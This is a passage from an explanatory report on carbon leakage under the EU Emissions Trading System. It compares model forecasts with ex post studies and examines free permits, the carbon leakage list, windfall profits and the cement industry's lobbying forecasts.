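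Känzig and colleagues also found that multinationals with more exposure to carbon prices cut investment and jobs in Europe, while their worldwide investment, employment and emissions did not change significantly. They take this as a sign that activity moved abroad. The evidence is weak, because they had worldwide emissions for only some of the companies and an effect can be insignificant just because the sample is small. Still, the African result does not contradict the one from the Carbon Disclosure Project survey, since a 2% rise around African sites could easily be too small to detect in a multinational's total emissions outside Europe.

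Some researchers have found leakage in the same types of data where others found none. According to Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, Ben-David and co-authors found that companies based in countries with stricter environmental laws emit less at home and more abroad. Ben-David's team also used the Carbon Disclosure Project survey, but compared countries' environmental regulation in general instead of isolating the ETS. In *Trade flows, carbon leakage and the EU Emissions Trading System*, Wang and Kuusi (2024) re-examined trade in embodied carbon using newer OECD data and a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from characteristics such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. They concluded that the ETS raised the carbon content of the EU's imports and lowered that of its exports. Chen and colleagues describe this leakage as small.

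Aichele and Felbermayr studied the Kyoto Protocol instead of a carbon price. As Dechezleprêtre and colleagues summarise it, countries that took on Kyoto targets imported 8% more embodied carbon from countries without targets, and their exports fell by 14%. Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, list objections to this well-known result. Naegele and Zaklan questioned how the Protocol could have caused leakage, since signing a treaty does not in itself raise a factory's costs. Other critics noted that a Kyoto target applies to a whole country and does not vary between industries, so its effect is hard to separate from other economic changes there.

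The evidence is more consistent for investment. Borghesi and co-authors found that the ETS led Italian companies to open slightly more foreign subsidiaries and had a larger effect on production at foreign subsidiaries, especially in sectors that trade heavily. Koch and Basse Mama found that the ETS encouraged only a small group of German multinationals to invest abroad. These companies had relatively little capital tied up in plant and equipment, so they could move more easily than the steel and cement producers that are usually expected to leave.

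Chen and colleagues pooled ex post estimates from carbon markets around the world, after excluding studies with a medium or high risk of bias.

| Where they looked for leakage | Studies pooled | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Emissions within companies | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Electricity trade between US states | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
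| Investment | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

The studies behind these numbers measured different things, so the rows can't be compared with one another, and none of the numbers is a leakage ratio. Only the effect on investment is clearly above zero. The investment average combines European studies with studies of China's regional pilot markets, and some of those studies only counted subsidiaries, so a new sales office would count as much as a new smelter.

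Companies in China's pilot carbon markets moved emissions to sister companies in other regions and directed investment away from regulated areas, even though the average carbon price was only about $5 a tonne. It is presumably easier to move production to the next province than to another continent. Electricity generation can presumably also move easily between neighbouring American states. Utilities in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market for power stations in the north-eastern United States, imported power from neighbouring states, mainly from gas plants. Chen and colleagues also found a small but statistically significant increase in coal-fired generation outside the regulated states.

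### Turning trade effects into a leakage ratio

An import share, such as the 34% in the French study, is not a leakage ratio. Suppose a company imports €100 million of regulated products, €29.7 million of it from outside the EU. If it cuts its purchases from EU suppliers to €57.7 million and buys the same amount as before from non-EU suppliers, the outside share rises to 34% even though foreign mills have not produced any more.

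Even if the company does buy more from abroad, customs records aren't enough to calculate a leakage ratio, because they contain neither the emissions per tonne of steel nor the size of the emissions cut in Europe. If the company spends an extra €4.3 million on foreign steel at €500 a tonne, it buys 8,600 tonnes. At 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, emissions abroad rise by 17,200 tonnes. The leakage ratio is 5% if the carbon price cut emissions in Europe by 344,000 tonnes, and 86% if it cut them by 20,000 tonnes.

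The African result also can't be converted into a leakage rate without knowing how much European emissions fell. Suppose a multinational's African plants emit 1 million tonnes of CO2 a year, and European carbon prices raise this by 2%, or 20,000 tonnes. Leakage to Africa is 2% if those prices led the company to cut its European emissions by 1 million tonnes, but 50% if they led it to cut only 40,000 tonnes. Any production that moved to Asia or the Americas would add to total leakage.

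Misch and Wingender argue that researchers often overlook how much a policy reduced domestic emissions. If the reduction was very small, the leakage ratio can be high even when the effect on trade is small. To estimate both parts of the ratio from the same data, they studied energy prices in 21 sectors and 38 countries between 2005 and 2015. Energy prices affect factories in a similar way to carbon prices but vary much more, largely because of taxes.

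They found that a 10% rise in energy prices cut a sector's emissions by about 5.2% and the carbon embodied in its exports by about 3.2%. Carbon embodied in imports hardly changed. The table applies these estimates to their figures for the UK and the 14 other countries that were in the EU before 2004.

| | Carbon (million tonnes of CO2) | Effect of a 10% rise in energy prices | Change (million tonnes) |
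|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied in exports | 298 | −3.2% | −9.6 |
| Embodied in imports | 790 | +0.16% | +1.2 |
| Domestic emissions | 1,384 | −5.2% | −72.4 |

Misch and Wingender assume that the rest of the world keeps consuming as much carbon as before, so foreign producers replace all the lost exports. Emissions abroad rise by 9.6 + 1.2 = 10.8 million tonnes. Dividing this by 72.4 gives a leakage ratio of 15%.

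Nearly all of this leakage comes from lost exports, which a study of imports would miss. The assumption about foreign consumption probably biases the estimate upward, since some customers would buy less if European goods became more expensive. The estimate also leaves out the effect of cheaper fuel on world markets, which biases it downward.

Leakage averaged 25% across individual countries, ranging from 7% for the United States to 46% for Switzerland. These differences come almost entirely from how much each country trades relative to its emissions, because Misch and Wingender applied the same percentage effects to every country. When they allowed the western European countries to respond differently from the rest, the average fell to 15%.

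For *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (2024), Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues collected emissions estimates and carbon prices for individual cement and steel plants in 140 countries from 2015 onwards. A price increase of $1 per tonne of CO2 reduced a plant's emissions by 1.3% on average. They then used a gravity model to estimate how differences in carbon prices changed trade in cement and steel, and concluded that leakage offset 13% of the domestic emissions cuts. The leakage came from countries importing more, not from switching to dirtier suppliers.

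This is probably the closest any ex post study has come to measuring leakage in the industries that worry policymakers most. But in the full paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, Teusch and colleagues say the 13% comes from back-of-the-envelope calculations. The average carbon price across all the plants was still only about $11 in 2021. The emissions data come from Climate TRACE, in which Känzig and colleagues found many missing values and many places where recorded emissions did not change from year to year.

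Aichele and Felbermayr calculated a higher ratio, around 40%. According to Misch and Wingender, the pair combined their own estimate of the increase in carbon imports with an estimate of domestic cuts from an earlier paper. The objections to the pair's trade results also apply to this figure.

### The years of high carbon prices

The permit price stayed below €10 until the end of 2017 and reached almost €100 in 2022. Studies of the price rise would be the most useful for judging the forecasts, but there are very few. Verde (2020), in *The impact of the EU emissions trading system on competitiveness*, surveyed the statistical evidence and found no sign of significant leakage, but warned that most of it came from the years up to 2012 and that hardly anyone had studied long-term effects on investment. The review by Chen and colleagues, published in February 2026, includes only articles found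 by May 2024. In January 2026, *Factsheet Klimaallianzen*, from the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt), still described the ex post evidence for leakage as limited.

Kuin's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Does the European Emission Trading System Cause Carbon Leakage?* (2024), is one of the few studies to include the price spike. Kuin compared the permit price with trade data up to 2022. A €100 increase in the price was associated with about 18% more imports into the EU and 18% fewer exports. For sectors on the carbon leakage list, imports were about 26% higher and exports about 26% lower.

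Kuin does not claim that the ETS caused these changes. Every sector faces the same permit price, so the method has no unaffected sectors for comparison and cannot separate the effect of carbon costs from a general decline in European industry. Some of the estimates were no longer statistically significant without the data for 2020–2022, when most of the price rise happened. Those were also the years of the pandemic and the surge in European gas prices, which hit many of the same energy-intensive industries.

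Kuin found a weaker link between the permit price and trade in sectors that narrowly miss the carbon leakage list than in sectors with lower emissions and less foreign trade. This counts against carbon costs as the main explanation for the changes in trade. Like listed sectors, those that narrowly miss the list are fairly exposed to carbon costs and foreign competition, but they get fewer free permits, so they should have suffered badly if permit costs were driving the changes.

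## Why the forecasts and the findings differ

The usual summary of the evidence is that models predict leakage but observed data don't show it. In 2014, Vivid Economics put typical leakage at 5–15% for general equilibrium models, 75–125% for its own model and 0–5% for econometric studies. The leakage figures in its list of econometric studies come from simulations with statistical models of the economy, not from measurements of what the EU ETS did. One of those simulations could only show leakage to other EU countries. The studies that ran regressions on real ETS data mostly reported no strong evidence of leakage and gave no leakage ratio.

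A fair comparison has to match the kind of leakage and the conditions, and it needs data precise enough to reveal a difference.

### Matching the kind of leakage

General equilibrium forecasts include leakage through cheaper fuel, which ex post studies cannot detect. Border charges reduce leakage through trade but do little about fuel prices, so their effect gives a rough estimate of the trade channel. In the models that Branger and Quirion pooled, a border charge lowered mean leakage from 14% to 6%. Trade therefore accounts for about 8 percentage points of the average forecast, or somewhat more if the charges stopped only part of the leakage through trade.

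The few ex post ratios for trade and relocation are no lower than this. Teusch and colleagues estimated 13% for cement and steel, and Misch and Wingender estimated 15% for western Europe. The point estimates of Dechezleprêtre and colleagues for multinationals imply 6–21%. All these figures are shaky, but they give no reason to think that general equilibrium models overestimated leakage.

The finding most often cited against the forecasts, an upper bound of 14% from the same study of multinationals, is compatible with nearly all of the 5–15% range and with a trade component of 8%. The bound rises to roughly 20–40% if the calculation counts only the emissions cuts that the ETS caused. With cuts of 0.4–0.5 million tonnes per company per year, 8% leakage would have added 32,000–40,000 tonnes abroad. The study could not statistically distinguish an increase of 110,000 tonnes from zero, so it had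 little chance of detecting leakage of the size the models predicted.

The gap is much wider for single industries. Forecasts for cement and steel in Vivid Economics' review vary widely. Dröge and co-authors forecast leakage of 20% for cement and 39% for steel at a carbon price of €14, if companies bought all their permits. Ponssard and Walker forecast 70–73% for cement at €50. Vivid Economics' own figures were higher still, far above 13%.

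In electricity, by contrast, forecasts and findings roughly agree. Chen and colleagues cite a forecast of 45% leakage from California's carbon market, and consider models of power trade between American states fairly consistent with later findings. The errors in forecasts for European industry therefore did not come from a general tendency of leakage models to predict leakage where there is none.

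### Free permits and the cost of one more tonne

A popular explanation for the gap is that free permits prevented the forecast leakage. Many of the models left out free permits, but European industry received most of its permits free. How well this explains the gap depends on how the EU allocated them.

If a steel mill emits 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel and has to buy a €20 permit for each tonne of CO2, each tonne of steel costs €40 more to make. If the government instead gives the mill a fixed number of free permits every year, however much it produces, an extra tonne of steel still uses up two permits that the mill could have sold for €40, so making it still costs €40 more. The free permits make the mill richer, but it still has the same reason to turn down an order that would earn less than €40 a tonne before carbon costs.

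If the government instead gives the mill 1.8 permits for every tonne of steel it makes, an extra tonne costs only €4 more, because the mill needs 0.2 permits beyond those it receives. The mill also keeps its full incentive to run more cleanly.

A fixed grant discourages closure if a plant loses its permits when it shuts. A mill that receives 1.8 million permits a year would give up €36 million annually by closing. The owner might keep it open at low output while foreign mills take over some of its orders. Branger and Quirion (2014) likewise argue in *Reaping the carbon rent* that permits not tied to current production deter relocation but do little to prevent leakage in the short run.

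In the first two trading phases, which ended in 2012, governments based most free permits on past emissions, so the system was close to a fixed grant. In the second phase, for example, cement plants received permits for about 179 million tonnes of CO2 a year but emitted about 132 million, largely because construction had collapsed. Branger and Quirion estimate that the industry made €3.5 billion from surplus permits over the two phases.

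A cement company could even profit by causing leakage. Nearly all of cement's emissions come from making clinker, its main ingredient, which emits about 0.8 tonnes of CO2 per tonne. With permits at €20, a company that imported a tonne of clinker instead of making it could sell about €16 worth of its free permits, as long as its plant stayed active enough to keep receiving them. Yet the EU became a net exporter of clinker in 2009, and its net trade had never exceeded 5% of production since 1990. High transport costs and idle European kilns explain this better than free permits do, because the permits did not make imported clinker less attractive.

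Other evidence also suggests that free permits left the cost of extra output largely unchanged. Vivid Economics cites estimates that companies earned windfall profits of €1–9 billion a year by charging customers for permits they had received free. Charging for the permits could lose them sales to foreign producers. It would also explain how French manufacturers could face higher prices for European steel, and look for suppliers elsewhere, while the steelmakers were getting most of their permits free.

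The EU later tied free permits more closely to output, which should have made them more effective. In 2021, it removed some sectors from the carbon leakage list, so they had to buy more of their permits. *A positive trade-off* (Hagendorn, Hattemer and Kalantzis, 2024) uses data for 2012–2022 to compare how those sectors and the ones still on the list responded to the permit price. The sectors removed from the list cut emissions more, while their production and prices changed only slightly.

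Production in these sectors might have fallen sharply if free permits had been preventing widespread relocation. But the EU had withdrawn these sectors' protection because it considered them less likely to relocate, and the data include only two years under the new rules. The result is weak evidence about cement or steel, which kept their protection.

Free permits do not eliminate leakage in the models either. In the forecasts that Chen and colleagues pooled, subsidies tied to output lowered leakage by about 6.5 percentage points, and the effect was not statistically significant.

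### Rescaling a forecast to the price companies paid

Vivid Economics noted that many modellers assumed carbon prices of €15–30, while permits cost about €4.50 when it wrote its report. It listed this as one reason why forecasts were higher than findings. A lower price certainly reduces the amount of leakage, but its effect on the leakage ratio is less obvious. In simplified form, the equations in Vivid Economics' model are:

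Output loss = market conditions × (carbon cost per tonne of product ÷ product price)

Carbon leakage = output leakage × (foreign emissions per tonne ÷ EU emissions per tonne)

The carbon price affects only the first equation. If the price falls by two-thirds, EU plants lose two-thirds less output and foreign plants gain two-thirds less, so the ratio of foreign gains to EU losses stays the same.

The forecast for British cement shows how much the conditions matter. In Vivid Economics' model, a price of €15 cut output by about half. The example below starts with an industry that emits 100 million tonnes of CO2 and assumes that:

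- output loss is proportional to the carbon cost of producing one more tonne
- the emissions from lost output all reappear abroad, which is the middle of the forecast range of 75–125%
- a €15 price would also lead plants to cut their emissions per tonne of cement by 10%, and a €4.50 price by 3%
- the industry has had time to adjust fully.

| Conditions | Output loss | Fall in CO2 inside (million tonnes) | Rise in CO2 outside (million tonnes) | L |
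|---|---|---|---|---|
| €15, no free permits | 50% | 55 | 50 | 91% |
| €4.50, fixed grant of free permits | 15% | 17.6 | 15 | 85% |
| €4.50, 90% of permits free and tied to output | 1.5% | 4.5 | 1.5 | 34% |

Using the actual price cuts leaked emissions by 70% but barely changes L. Tying free permits to output reduces both, because plants lose much less business but still have the full €4.50 incentive to cut emissions. In the last row, leaked emissions are 3% of the original forecast. If the adjustment took ten years, leaked emissions would grow by 150,000 tonnes a year, which would be very hard to detect in trade statistics.

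The real system was somewhere between the last two rows, and proportionality may not hold for large price changes. Still, the same model could have produced both results, so finding almost no leakage at €4.50 does not show that the €15 forecast was 97% too high.

Chen and colleagues also found that the carbon price did little to explain why some models forecast higher leakage ratios than others. A $10 higher price was associated with a ratio about 2 percentage points lower, and the relationship was not statistically significant among models that cover only part of the economy. Low prices are therefore a good explanation for why economists had trouble detecting leakage, but they do little to explain a low leakage ratio.

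### How much the missing emissions cuts matter

In Vivid Economics' example, a 10% cut in emissions per tonne lowered leakage from 125% to 66%. Branger and Quirion estimate that the ETS cut the cement industry's emissions by only about 2% between 2005 and 2011 through technical changes, mainly the use of less clinker. They estimate cuts of 12% in the United Kingdom and 5% in Germany, but found no clear reduction in France, Spain, Italy or Poland. Rising coal prices may also have caused some of the cuts.

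In Vivid Economics' example, where output falls by 10%, a 2% cut in emissions per tonne, instead of 10%, lowers leakage only to 106%. If output falls by just 1%, the same 2% cut lowers leakage to 42%. Small technical improvements can therefore greatly reduce the leakage ratio when the industry loses little business, as was probably the case at the prices of those years.

### Slow effects and noisy data

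Many forecasts describe an industry after it has finished adjusting, which could take more than a decade. Contracts can delay leakage further. Vivid Economics cites a 2008 study by Reinaud in which long-term electricity contracts and similar arrangements left only 18% of European aluminium capacity exposed to higher power prices.

A study covering five years may miss leakage that happens later. The clearest ex post evidence of leakage concerns investment, which fits this explanation. But companies in China's pilot carbon markets redirected investment within about three years despite very low carbon prices, so economists can sometimes find leakage even when prices are low and the period is short.

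Leakage is also hard to see because trade changes so much for other reasons. In 2007, during a building boom, Spain's net imports of clinker equaled 34% of its own production. When the boom ended, Spain became an exporter. A 1% or 2% effect from carbon prices would be almost impossible to detect among changes that large.

Even when studies are pooled, an "insignificant" effect on trade is compatible with a wide range of leakage ratios. In the trade studies that Chen and colleagues combined, the average effect was an increase of 3%, with a confidence interval from −3% to 9%. In Misch and Wingender's figures for western Europe, imports contained 790 million tonnes of CO2, and a 10% rise in energy prices cut domestic emissions by about 72 million tonnes. If a carbon price achieved the same cut and raised the carbon in imports by 9%, or 71 million tonnes, leakage would be close to 100%. If the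 carbon in imports rose by 3%, leakage would be 33%, and if it didn't rise, there would be no leakage from imports. This is only a rough illustration, because the pooled studies measured trade in different ways.

*Empirical evidence and projections of carbon leakage* (Caron, 2022) concludes that economists have not yet settled how large leakage is likely to be.

### The simulation that needed a high carbon price

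Coster and colleagues compared a model with real events more directly than most researchers do. They built a model of how French manufacturers choose suppliers and estimated most of it from data for 2004, before the ETS began. They then added a carbon tax of €100 per tonne on regulated goods made inside the ETS and ran the same regression on the simulated and real companies.

| Regulated goods from outside the ETS, relative to unregulated ones | Customs data, 2005–2019 | Simulation at €100 |
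|---|---|---|
| Rise in import share | 13% | 14% |
| Rise in probability of importing from a given country | 15% | 5% |

The simulation reproduced the shift in import shares but only a third of the movement to new source countries. When the researchers tried other tax rates, a rate of about €70 matched the import shares best. Permits cost far less than that throughout the years in the data, and less than €10 from 2013 to 2017. At first glance, real companies responded several times more strongly per euro than the simulated ones, which would mean that the model under-predicts leakage.

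Coster and colleagues suggest two reasons why new sourcing responds only weakly in the model. Real companies may have looked for new suppliers because they expected carbon prices to rise, whereas the simulated companies respond only to the current tax. Carbon regulation may also have added fixed costs, such as paperwork, to buying from suppliers inside the ETS, and the model leaves these out.

It's also possible that the model is about right and the ETS caused only part of the shift in the customs data, with energy prices and changes in the buyers' own industries causing the rest. In that case, the model would reproduce the ETS's share at a lower carbon price.

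The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Coster and colleagues chose one of the model's settings to achieve it. This setting determines how easily manufacturers can replace regulated goods with unregulated ones. With a different value, a different carbon price might have fitted the data best, so neither €100 nor €70 measures how strongly companies respond. The simulated response also grows in jumps, because a company must pay a fixed cost before it can buy from a new country. Rescaling a forecast in proportion to the price, as in the cement example, can therefore give a wrong result.

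The simulation also shows how a small shift in trade can produce a high leakage ratio. The €100 tax reduced the emissions embodied in French companies' purchases from inside the ETS by 2.51 million tonnes and raised those from outside by 1.83 million tonnes, a ratio of 73%. But the model does not let suppliers adopt cleaner technology. If suppliers inside the ETS had also cut their emissions by 5 million tonnes, the ratio would have been 24%. Coster and colleagues caution that their model covers only French buyers and cannot show what happened to world emissions.

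### Wrong, untested or impossible to judge

A forecast can differ from later findings because it was wrong, because the conditions it assumed never occurred, or because the data are too imprecise to judge it. The reason is not the same for all the main forecasts.

| Forecast | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| About 8% leakage through trade (average of general equilibrium models) | 6–21% in the few studies that allow a ratio | Data too imprecise to judge |
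| 75–125% leakage for cement and flat steel (Vivid Economics) | 13% for cement and steel | Conditions never occurred |
| No EU cement production by 2020 at prices above €35 without free permits (Boston Consulting Group) | Price below €10 from 2013 to 2017, and most permits free | Conditions never occurred |
| No investment leakage (models in which capital cannot move abroad) | Investment leakage in Europe and China | Wrong, and too low |
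| 42–45% leakage from American power markets | Increased generation outside the regulated states | Broadly supported |

The clearest error in the table understated leakage. Some of the high forecasts for cement and steel probably overstated it, partly because they treat foreign and domestic products as identical. But no one can say by how much, because no government has charged European cement makers €15 or more a tonne for all their emissions while leaving them unprotected.

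The high forecasts have never been tested, so their accuracy is unproven. Anyone who quoted 75–125% as the leakage the ETS would actually cause was wrong, even if the model was sound.

Modellers also had to assume a carbon price, and for years the prices they assumed were too high. Later projections were too low. According to Hagendorn and colleagues, the average permit price in 2023 was double the €40 peak that analysts had projected in 2018. The Umweltbundesamt expects the risk of leakage to grow as prices rise and free permits decline. In cement and steel, however, the border charge will replace free permits, so economists will still not observe the unprotected market that the highest leakage forecasts described.

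## What industry claimed and what exemptions it received

The highest leakage forecasts for cement are for a case in which companies buy every permit and have no other protection. Cement companies had some reason to fear this in 2008, when the EU was negotiating the ETS rules for 2013 to 2020. The European Commission wanted manufacturers to buy a growing share of their permits at auction, reaching all of them in 2020. Few industries had more to lose than cement, because the product is cheap and making it emits a lot of CO2, both from the fuel burned and from the limestone heated.

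### The forecasts of 2008

Two German cement associations commissioned a study from the consultancy McKinsey. One of them, the Bundesverband der Deutschen Zementindustrie, reported in its announcement *Cement industry faces extinction if CO2 certificates are auctioned off* that McKinsey had found that imports from outside the ETS would replace at least half of Germany's clinker production if companies had to buy all their permits by 2020.

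Cembureau, the European cement association, hired the Boston Consulting Group, which forecast that a permit price of €25 would put more than 80% of European cement production "at risk of offshoring" (quoted in Ehrenstein and Neyland, *Economic under-determination*, 2021). In December 2008, days before the final negotiations, Cembureau's chief executive warned that a price of €35 would leave no integrated cement production in the EU (KHL, *Cembureau concerns over carbon trading plans*, 2008). He put the loss at 40,000 jobs and €4.2 billion a year.

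| Forecast | Sponsor | Permit price | Policy assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, for Germany | German cement associations | Not stated in the announcement's summary | Full auctioning by 2020 | Imports replace at least half of clinker output |
| BCG, for the EU | Cembureau | €25 | No free permits | More than 80% of output "at risk" |
| Cembureau, for the EU | Cembureau | €35 | Full auctioning in 2020 | No integrated production left |

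"At risk" apparently meant that importing cement would cost less than making it. *UK cement firms in CO2 pricing fears* (International Cement Review, 2008) gives this explanation for BCG's finding that a permit price above £28 would threaten Britain's entire cement industry. Permits then cost about £19.50, and the industry expected to pay £32 within five years. A cost comparison can identify vulnerable plants, but concluding from it that production would end entirely assumes that every vulnerable plant closes.

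The comparison had some basis. Making a tonne of clinker emits about 0.8 tonnes of CO2, so a permit price of €35 adds €28 to its cost. A cement executive later told Ehrenstein and Neyland that shipping a tonne of cement from China to Rotterdam cost €7, when cement sold for €60–70. If a foreign producer's other costs are similar, a kiln near a port would struggle to compete with imports. But hauling cement by road is expensive, and most plants sell within about 200 kilometres, so kilns far inland are much less exposed to foreign competition.

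Individual companies also made threats. In February 2008 the head of Lafarge told the Commission in a letter that the company might move four planned projects, worth €1 billion, out of the EU. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, used the letter as one of its sources for *The EU*, a hostile account of the lobbying. According to Construction Briefing's *Heidelberg attacks EU carbon trading plans* (2008), HeidelbergCement said that the new rules could, in the worst case, add €920 million to its annual costs from 2013, and that it could replace its German plants with two new ones in China for €300 million.

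The €920 million appears to be what HeidelbergCement would have paid to buy all its permits at auction, which the Commission did not plan to require of manufacturers until 2020. The company owned 36 of the EU's roughly 200 cement plants. A proportional share of the industry's average emissions in 2008–2012 would be about 24 million tonnes a year, so €920 million would have paid for every permit it needed at almost €39 each. The implied price would be lower if its plants emitted more before the recession. Under the final rules, even sectors with no special protection received free permits for 80% of their benchmark in 2013.

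The European Parliament rejected many of industry's demands that autumn. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the German, Dutch, Swedish and British governments had studied the risk and concluded that auctioning would have little effect on their economies. These governments became more sympathetic to industry as the recession deepened. France, which was chairing the negotiations, moved the decision to the European Council, where a single government could block the whole climate package.

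On 12 December 2008, the heads of government agreed that sectors at risk of leakage would keep their free permits until 2020. In ZKG's *The cement industry's future in times marked by climate protection*, the president of the German cement federation welcomed the exemption from full auctioning, although he expected the number of available permits to fall by 21%.

### How sectors got onto the carbon leakage list

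The Commission then had a year to decide which sectors were at risk. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2009) sets out three tests, and a sector needed to pass only one:

- carbon costs of at least 5% of gross value added, and trade intensity above 10%
- carbon costs of at least 30% of gross value added
- trade intensity above 30%.

Gross value added is a sector's sales minus the goods and services it buys. Trade intensity is imports plus exports, divided by turnover plus imports, counting only trade with countries outside the EU. The law set the permit price for the calculation at €30, the figure in the Commission's earlier analysis.

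Officials still had to choose what share of their permits companies would pay for. Several industry representatives insisted on 100%, arguing that the policy would eventually reach that level and that investors had to consider the full cost. Some environmental groups replied that the law referred to the costs it actually imposed, which were much lower. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that industry won this argument. *Carbon leakage and the future of the EU ETS market* (De Bruyn, Nelissen and Koopman, 2013) put the Commission's assumption at 60% for sectors on the list.

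De Bruyn and colleagues, of the consultancy CE Delft, counted 151 sectors on the resulting list. These were 60% of the sectors assessed and produced 95% of industrial emissions. Clockmakers and producers of ice cream and imitation jewellery qualified on trade alone, although permits are a trivial expense for them. Makers of frozen chips qualified as a subsector after potato processing as a whole had failed. Cement qualified on cost alone, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 December 2009* (2009). The EU traded too little cement with the rest of the world for it to pass either of the other tests.

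De Bruyn and colleagues then repeated the assessment with the same data but three different assumptions. They lowered the permit price from €30 to €12 and the share of permits that companies would have to buy from 60% to 20%. They also stopped counting trade with countries that had joined the ETS or planned to link their own carbon markets to it. Only 33% of sectors, accounting for 10% of industrial emissions, still qualified, and cement, steel, refining and paper were no longer among them.

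Much depended on the assumptions. Suppose, for example, that making a tonne of cement emits 0.65 tonnes of CO2 and adds €30 of value.

| Assumptions | Carbon cost per tonne of cement | Share of value added | Passes the 30% test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| €30 a permit, companies buy 100% | €19.50 | 65% | Yes |
| €30 a permit, companies buy 60% | €11.70 | 39% | Yes |
| €12 a permit, companies buy 20% | €1.56 | 5% | No |

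The European Climate Foundation, which funds climate campaigns, paid for this reassessment, and its price forecast was also wrong. De Bruyn and colleagues expected permits to cost €12 at most in 2020, but by early 2021 they cost more than €30. Each side assumed a price that suited its case, but the Commission's assumption was law, so companies received free permits as if they faced a €30 price in years when permits cost less than €10.

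### What happened to cement

Cement makers never faced full auctioning and kept their free permits. European clinker output fell sharply after 2008, most of all in Spain, Italy and Greece, because construction collapsed. The Umweltbundesamt found that clinker output from 2005 to 2017 closely followed building activity in most of the countries it studied. Between 2013 and 2017, output rose in all of them except France and Italy. The EU had become a net exporter of clinker in 2009, so imports did not take over the market.

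In Britain, the downturn had already led Lafarge to close a kiln in Wiltshire, Castle Cement to mothball a plant and Cemex to announce another closure by November 2008, when BCG's warning appeared. If the EU had introduced auctioning that year, the industry could have pointed to these closures as proof of carbon leakage.

Researchers who looked for leakage mostly found none. CECILIA2050, a European research project, found no short-run leakage in cement or steel. The European Commission's *Carbon Leakage Evidence Project* (2016) found no evidence of leakage from 2005 to 2012 in any energy-intensive sector it studied. Some sectors had imported more or exported less, mainly because of changes in world demand and the prices of inputs such as energy. The project could not rule out that free permits had prevented leakage.

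The free permits could give cement plants a reason to produce more than they otherwise would. From 2013, a plant lost half its permits if it ran below 50% of its historical output, but kept them all if it stayed just above that level. Suppose a plant gets 800,000 permits a year, based on past output of 1 million tonnes of clinker. If it makes 490,000 tonnes, it gets only 400,000 permits the next year. If it makes 20,000 tonnes more, it keeps the other 400,000, which are worth €2.8 million at €7 each. That is €140 for each extra tonne of clinker, about twice the price of cement.

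Economists found that many plants kept their output just above the threshold, and a cement executive interviewed by Ehrenstein and Neyland admitted that his company used the rule to maximise its free permits. Some of the surplus clinker went to countries with no climate policy, including some in South America. The campaign group Sandbag called this carbon leakage in reverse. Spanish producers also raised the share of clinker in their cement from 76% in 2008 to 80% in 2013, which increased the emissions from each tonne. The rule was meant to stop emissions from moving abroad, but it probably raised emissions in Europe.

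### Windfall profits

Free permits were meant for companies that could not pass carbon costs on to their customers. De Bruyn, Juijn and Schep (2021), in *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS 2008-2019*, estimated how much companies earned by passing those costs on anyway. Carbon Market Watch, which campaigns against free permits, commissioned the study. It covered the 15 industrial sectors with the highest emissions in 19 countries.

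| Source of extra profit, 2008–2019 | Estimate (2019 prices) |
|---|---|
| Receiving more free permits than needed | €1.6 billion |
| Using cheaper international credits in place of permits | €3 billion |
| Charging customers for permits received free | €26–46 billion |

The total is between €30 billion and just over €50 billion, of which cement makers earned €7.1–10.3 billion. Airlines, which had to buy some of their permits, lost about €150 million.

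The largest item in the table is the least certain. De Bruyn and colleagues estimated these profits by multiplying the value of the free permits by cautious rates of cost pass-through from earlier studies, rather than finding the profits in company accounts. They then subtracted the profit that companies would have lost as higher prices reduced their market share. In every sector the gain exceeded the loss. They left out the cost of cutting emissions and the higher electricity prices that many companies paid. Because they started from pass-through rates above zero, their total is not new evidence that pass-through took place.

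If the rates are about right, companies that said they could not pass on their carbon costs were wrong, or at least exaggerating. Auctioning could still have hurt them. Suppose a permit costs €20 per tonne of CO2 and a company raises its prices by €12 for each tonne it emits. With free permits, it earns an extra €12 a tonne. If it has to buy the permits, the same price rise leaves it €8 a tonne short. Passing on costs can also lose a company many of its customers, as it did for cement in Vivid Economics' model.

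The profits are stronger evidence against free permits as a remedy. To the extent that companies raised their prices, consumers paid for permits that the companies had received for free, and foreign producers still gained an advantage. De Bruyn and colleagues conclude that free permits may be a poor way to prevent leakage.

### Industry claims and academic models

Academic economists also published high leakage forecasts for cement. In *CO2 abatement, competitiveness and leakage in the European cement industry*, Demailly and Quirion (2006) forecast substantial leakage if governments gave out free permits as a fixed grant, and almost none if they tied the permits to output. A group of British, French and German researchers published a series of similar models from 2008. One of the researchers told Ehrenstein and Neyland that leakage was possible but that the rates were not predictions. The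 models compared ways of allocating permits, and a high rate under one method was a reason to consider another.

Industry associations used the high rates differently. After Vivid Economics completed its study for the British government, Cembureau, the European cement association, told International Cement Review that a €30 carbon price "would result in the shutdown of all UK cement production". The magazine wrote that the association had "confirmed" the finding.

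The number fits the model, in which British cement makers lost about half their output at €15. But the quotation omits that this was an upper bound for an industry without free permits, and British cement makers were then getting most of theirs free. Cembureau explained the shutdown by saying that cement is the same product wherever it comes from, which was one of the assumptions that raised the estimate.

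Industry cannot fairly be blamed for every error in its forecasts. BCG's €25 price was lower than the Commission's €30, and almost nobody foresaw a decade of cheap permits. But companies and associations exaggerated when they used these forecasts. They presented a worst case as the likely outcome, pressed officials to count costs that companies did not yet face, and quoted an upper bound without saying that it was one.

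There is good evidence that academic results influenced industry's claims, but no one appears to have shown that cement companies paid for, or otherwise steered, the academic models that gave high leakage rates. Companies could have influenced the models through data, since they hold the cost and output figures that modellers need, and industry associations helped calculate the EU's benchmarks for that reason. But academic models also erred in ways that hurt industry's case. For instance, they assumed that capital could not move abroad, and modellers working to please cement companies would hardly have ruled out the relocation that those companies were threatening.

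### Industry's reply

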